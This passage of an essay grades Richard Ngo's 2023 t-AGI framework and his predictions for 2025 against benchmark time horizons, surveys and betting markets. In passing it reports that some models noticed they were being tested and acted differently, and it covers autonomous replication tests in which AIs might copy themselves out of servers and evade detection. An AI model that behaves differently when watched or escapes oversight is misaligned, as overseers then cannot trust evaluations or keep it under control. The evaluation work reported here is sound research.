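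This is good evidence for Byrnes's claim that the kind of work matters, but not for his "forever". The same report rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the verdict that no design was useful, unless a design can be a borderline pass and still be one nobody would run. Benjamin Todd pointed out a similar pattern in METR's original paper, where AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, though none of those tasks was as messy as novel research.

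Task length is also hard to separate from the kind of work involved. Reinforcement learning helps less when success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Many long tasks are like this, so AI may struggle with them partly because its success is hard to judge quickly. That would also explain its weakness on shorter tasks that need judgment.

Models look less capable on real work than on benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That standard is closer than METR's pass mark to Ngo's comparison with experts, although one research organisation is a narrow sample of work.

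OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of its researchers' tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The type of task made a large difference. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running trained models. If those tasks are of similar length, Ord's formula implies that the agents' half-life is about six times longer for monitoring than for the coding. The unevenness objection therefore holds even within one company's research, and the weaker area here is programming, which AI is usually good at.

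Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. The longest task an AI has completed is a poor guide to its t, because an agent can complete some tasks that take people several days and still fail more than half of those that take an afternoon.

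Naam argues that OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google show that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do. He converted models' scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons at 80% success. When he matched the models, these horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he got 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. He says benchmarks need tasks that a machine can score, so they favour clear-cut problems over messy real work.

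Critics replied that Epoch's index may be the wrong basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the data, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The point about Anthropic does not affect the matched comparison, which still leaves a factor of 33. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at the 80% success threshold. If 15% of the tasks that employees hand over cannot be done as described, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it will manage only on very short tasks.

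The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours, about a fifteenth of the working-week horizon measured on METR's tasks. So Naam is probably right that benchmarks overstate the level, though by less than his largest ratios suggest.

Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower is less well supported. With METR's average slope, the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is about 1.75 doublings of the horizon, or one every four months, which is close to METR's rate. The slower growth he found at 80% may partly reflect impossible tasks, which would hold that figure down however capable the agents became. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, in which case the success rates understate progress at every length.

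## How Ngo's predictions for the end of 2025 turned out

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* also lists things Ngo expected neural networks to do by the end of 2025. He gave each a probability above 50% and said the list rested mostly on intuition, informed by the framework. The deadline was 2.75 years after the Twitter thread in which he first posted the list. His own guesses were mostly closer to two years, but he allowed extra time because other people would apply different standards.

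If Ngo gave each of his ten predicted achievements a probability just above 50%, say 55%, he should have expected four or five of them to fail. He does not appear to have publicly graded the list, so the verdicts here are based on other people's measurements.

### The ten achievements

Two sources cover several of the predictions. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of government tests of more than 30 advanced systems. Epoch AI collected the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025 to see how a group of forecasters had done. For romance, the evidence comes from opinion polls, including Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, a November 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults. For peer review, it comes from a play-money betting market, Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of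 2025*.

| Ngo's prediction | Evidence from 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level situational awareness, such as understanding that they are neural networks and how their actions affect the world | UK AI Security Institute found a few cases in over 2,700 transcripts where models noticed a test and acted differently | Undecidable |
| Write better multi-step plans than any human, across many domains | UK AI Security Institute found models better than PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols, which is only one domain | Undecidable |
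| Do better than most peer reviewers | Traders on Manifold gave this 73% in August | Undecidable |
| Design, code and distribute whole apps, except the most complex | Commercial app builders could write and publish simple web apps on request | Met |
| Outdo any human at any computer task that takes an ordinary office worker up to 10 minutes | Epoch AI lists a best score of 72.6% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks | Not met |
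| Write award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books | No agreed test of unaided AI writing | Undecidable |
| Generate coherent five-minute films | A feature film made of AI-generated footage premiered in November | Met |
| Pass the 2023 replication tests of ARC, whose testing team became METR | UK AI Security Institute saw two models score over 60% on a different set of replication tests | Undecidable |
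| 5% of US adults report several romantic or sexual interactions with a chat AI, and 1% a strong attachment | Verasight found that 6.4% had felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot | Met |
| AIs sharing an environment cooperate on a complex task without multi-agent training | Developers seldom disclose enough about training to check the condition | Undecidable |

In total, three predictions were met, one was not, and six can't be decided, so the true number of successes could be anything from three to nine. If the ten predictions were independent and each had a 55% chance, the total would fall in that range about 97% of the time. The list therefore can't show whether Ngo's probabilities were too high or too low.

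The failure is clear because Ngo wrote "any" twice. OSWorld's 361 tasks include adding page numbers to a document and duplicating slides, and a person can finish most of them within three minutes. The best agent still failed more than a quarter of the tasks. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that products built on such agents, which could book a trip or order food, also struggled to attract users. Cal Newport, whose book had inspired Byrnes's rival scale, reached a similar view in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, writing that nobody knew how to build the digital employees that companies had promised for 2025.

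The verdict on apps is lenient, since a person still had to ask for the app and usually to approve its release. Films need some leniency too. Jackson, a film-maker, says AI generated his film *My Boyfriend is a Superhero!?*, which premiered on 23 November 2025, from end to end. Short of the Week also reported on an AI film festival that had moved into a large hall at Lincoln Center in New York, where it showed shorts by human film-makers using AI. People still did much of the work. In May 2025, commenters in Manifold's *will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie* pointed out that somebody had to stitch the shots together and that characters' voices changed between clips. Ngo wrote "autonomously" about apps but only "generate" about films, so a human editor probably doesn't disqualify them. The evidence falls short if he meant a whole film from a single prompt.

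Ngo's prediction about the replication tests can't be judged, because he named a particular version and the best later results come from a different one. Success rates on the newer tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The institute thought success in the real world was unlikely, which agrees with Ngo's caveat that AIs would not be able to copy themselves out of secure servers or avoid detection by cloud providers who were looking for them.

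### Peer review, plans and romance

JacobPfau, who opened the peer-review market, planned to settle it by asking Ngo in January 2026 whether AI had overtaken the median reviewer at a recent ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. He would ask whether readers preferred the AI's reviews when they didn't know who wrote them, and whether the AI was better at spotting important errors. If Ngo's two answers differed, he would settle the market at 50%.

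The traders disagreed about what a review is for. Pfau had glanced through the reviews of papers that ICLR rejected in 2024 and thought that more than a tenth could have come from someone who had read only one page. Such reviewers are not hard to beat. Another trader, Jacy, replied that most of the value of peer review comes from the few papers with a serious technical flaw. A baggage scanner that always reports "no bomb" is useless, even though it is right about nearly every bag.

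Jacy's test is the one a journal editor should care about, but Pfau's is closer to what Ngo wrote, which was only that AI would do better than most reviewers. On that reading, the prediction may well have come true. Pfau considered a 2024 preprint strong evidence on readers' preferences, though it did not show that AI caught more mistakes. The market's 73% price adds little evidence because it was a forecast, and because Pfau, who would settle the market on his own judgment, had become the second-largest holder of "yes" bets. This annoyed Jacy, though Pfau promised to sell his bets before settling the market.

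Ngo's prediction about plans drew objections from the start, and he clarified that he did not mean AI would beat the best human in every domain. For example, he expected AI to write better business plans than any one person could, averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey. Nobody is likely to run that comparison. The laboratory results are the closest substitute, and they are strong. The institute found that people without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol if they used AI rather than the internet alone. However, the same models could not reliably carry out a long design task from start to finish. Ngo had allowed for this, remarking that writing down plans "doesn't get you very far".

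Romance looks easier to assess because people can be surveyed, but each pollster asks a different question. MaxR (2021) posed a question about romantic AI companions on the forecasting site Metaculus, and it closed as "ambiguous". Even with its margin of error of 3.2 points, the Verasight figure is well above Ngo's 1% if a "connection" counts as a strong attachment. It doesn't measure repeated interactions, which the 5% requires. At the other extreme, The Independent reported a survey by Vantage Point in which 28% of 1,012 adults claimed an intimate or romantic relationship with an AI. Apple's Siri came fourth among the platforms they named, which suggests that some respondents interpreted the question loosely.

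A survey of young adults is more useful. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* found that 15% of Americans aged 18 to 30 who are dating, engaged or married regularly talk to chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. People of that age make up about a fifth of US adults. If single people do it as often, young adults account for about three of the five percentage points Ngo's prediction requires, and only 2 or 3% of older adults would need to do it to reach the total. Talker Research found that 15% of men and 8% of women had had flirty conversations with a chatbot, though some may have done so only once and Ngo specified "multiple". I would expect a survey using Ngo's exact words to have passed 5% by the deadline, but by a small enough margin that different wording could change the result.

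No such survey exists for fiction. A reader of *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) proposed a contest in which entrants submit a fully automated novel-writing system, the organisers run it on at least $1,000 worth of computation, and the resulting book competes on the market. Something like this would be needed to separate the AI's work from that of the person who prompts it, picks the best draft and cuts the bad chapters.

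### What Ngo expected humans to do better

Ngo also predicted that the best humans would still be better, though much slower, at writing novels, robustly pursuing a plan over several days, generating scientific breakthroughs, and typical manual labour. All four predictions seem to have held at the end of 2025.

The evidence is strongest for the prediction about plans. METR's highest published time horizon at that point, reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, was under five hours at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. METR said it would be surprised if further work put the 50% figure above 20 hours. The verdict on novels is a matter of taste, but few critics would have disputed it. On manual labour, Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* recorded Gary Marcus's forecast that domestic robots would still be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. No robot in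 2025 could do nearly as wide a range of manual tasks as a person.

Ngo also predicted that neural networks would have proved at least one novel theorem. Taken literally, this is a very low bar, since a new theorem can be trivial. Traders in Manifold's *Neural nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem* still gave it only a 38% chance in April 2025, largely because they disagreed about what counted. Some thought a faster sorting routine that a neural network had discovered in 2023 should count, but others found it unimpressive. Even OpenAI expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026, according to Taylor.

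That forecast was far too cautious, and mathematics is the clearest example of how events in 2026 overturned Ngo's list. In 2025 AI systems won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but all failed its hardest problem. In July 2026 several got full marks, and by then AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, according to Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The claim about plans lasting several days has also weakened, because agents now finish some week-long software tasks, though a 50% success rate is hardly robust.

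Kokotajlo replied to Ngo in 2023 that anything AI could not do by the end of 2025 it would be able to do by the end of 2027, except manual labour, which might take a year or two longer.

### Where Ngo placed AI on the scale

Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, were close to being one-minute AGIs, and were a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

Nobody has seriously disputed the one-second claim. Byrnes noted that a chess grandmaster who thinks for one second per move would easily beat GPT-4, but a system can lose at chess and still beat people at most one-second tasks.

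Ngo's claim that AI was "close to" mastering one-minute tasks was about right. *AI Doubling Rate* reproduces METR's original figures, which give GPT-3.5 a 50% horizon of 36 seconds and GPT-4 one of 5.4 minutes. At METR's average slope, GPT-4's 80% horizon would be about one minute, almost exactly where Ngo put it. However, these figures are for software tasks. Ngo's examples of one-minute tasks include blurring an image in Photoshop, and even at the end of 2024 the best agent completed only 24.5% of OSWorld's tasks.

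The one-hour claim can be checked against dated test results. In March 2025, two years after Ngo's thread, METR measured a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models, and GPT-5 passed two hours that August. The UK institute's own software tests showed similar progress, with models succeeding at less than 5% of tasks of an hour or more in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. But no model had reached an hour at 80% success by the end of 2025. One of METR's own researchers later complained that people overstate the precision of its measurements, so a difference of a few months should not count for or against Ngo.

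Outside software, the results were mixed. Ngo's one-hour row includes exams, legal opinions, therapy and online errands. By 2025, AI was clearly good at exams, and in the institute's tests it beat biology PhDs on open-ended questions by up to 60%. But it was clearly bad at online errands. Whether it beat most experts on *most* such tasks depends on which tasks are counted, but Ngo's estimate of a couple of years was a good one for someone writing a few weeks after GPT-4's release.

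### How other forecasters did

Epoch's study provides a comparison. In a survey by AI Digest around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the state of AI a year later. Most had some background in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
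| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results more accurately than real-world outcomes, which they predicted badly. Cotra, who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had somewhat overestimated benchmark results and greatly underestimated revenue. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

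Computer use is the only subject that this survey and Ngo's list directly share. AI got better at it in 2025 than the median forecaster expected, but still fell far short of what Ngo had predicted in 2023. His error is common. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 she checked had overestimated AI, partly because people who make bold short-term forecasts tend to have high expectations. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as its own scenario had predicted. Ngo had a harder task than Epoch's forecasters because he was predicting nearly three years ahead instead of one. But he also made his predictions harder to check, because Epoch's forecasters were predicting numbers that somebody was going to publish.

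### Ngo's judgment and his framework

Scoring the ten achievements would test Ngo's intuitions about AI more than his framework. For example, romance with chatbots depends on what people want from them, and cooperation between AIs has no obvious task length.

Some of the predictions are hard to reconcile with the scale. Ngo lists reviewing scientific papers and developing apps as one-day tasks, and a 50,000-word book takes most authors months. Yet he expected AI to manage all three by the end of 2025, when, by his own estimate, it would only recently have become a 1-hour AGI. He must have expected AI to be unusually good at particular kinds of work, namely writing and programming.

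The prediction that failed doesn't follow from the framework either, and Ngo would have done better here by applying his own rule of thumb. Under that rule, a 100t-AGI is far better than any human at tasks of length t, so AI should beat everyone at ten-minute tasks once it can handle tasks of about 1,000 minutes, or 17 hours. At the end of 2025 it had not reached a third of that length, even on METR's software tasks with a success rate of 50%.

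The placement claims are a fairer test, and they came out well, at least for software. The things Ngo reserved for humans also fit the scale, since novels, plans over several days and scientific breakthroughs are all long tasks. But a sensible observer in 2023 could have drawn up the same list without the framework, and one item on it, manual labour, isn't a cognitive task. Later events reflect less well on the framework. Ngo put novel scientific discoveries in the one-month row, but their length gave no reason to expect that AI would make them first in mathematics.
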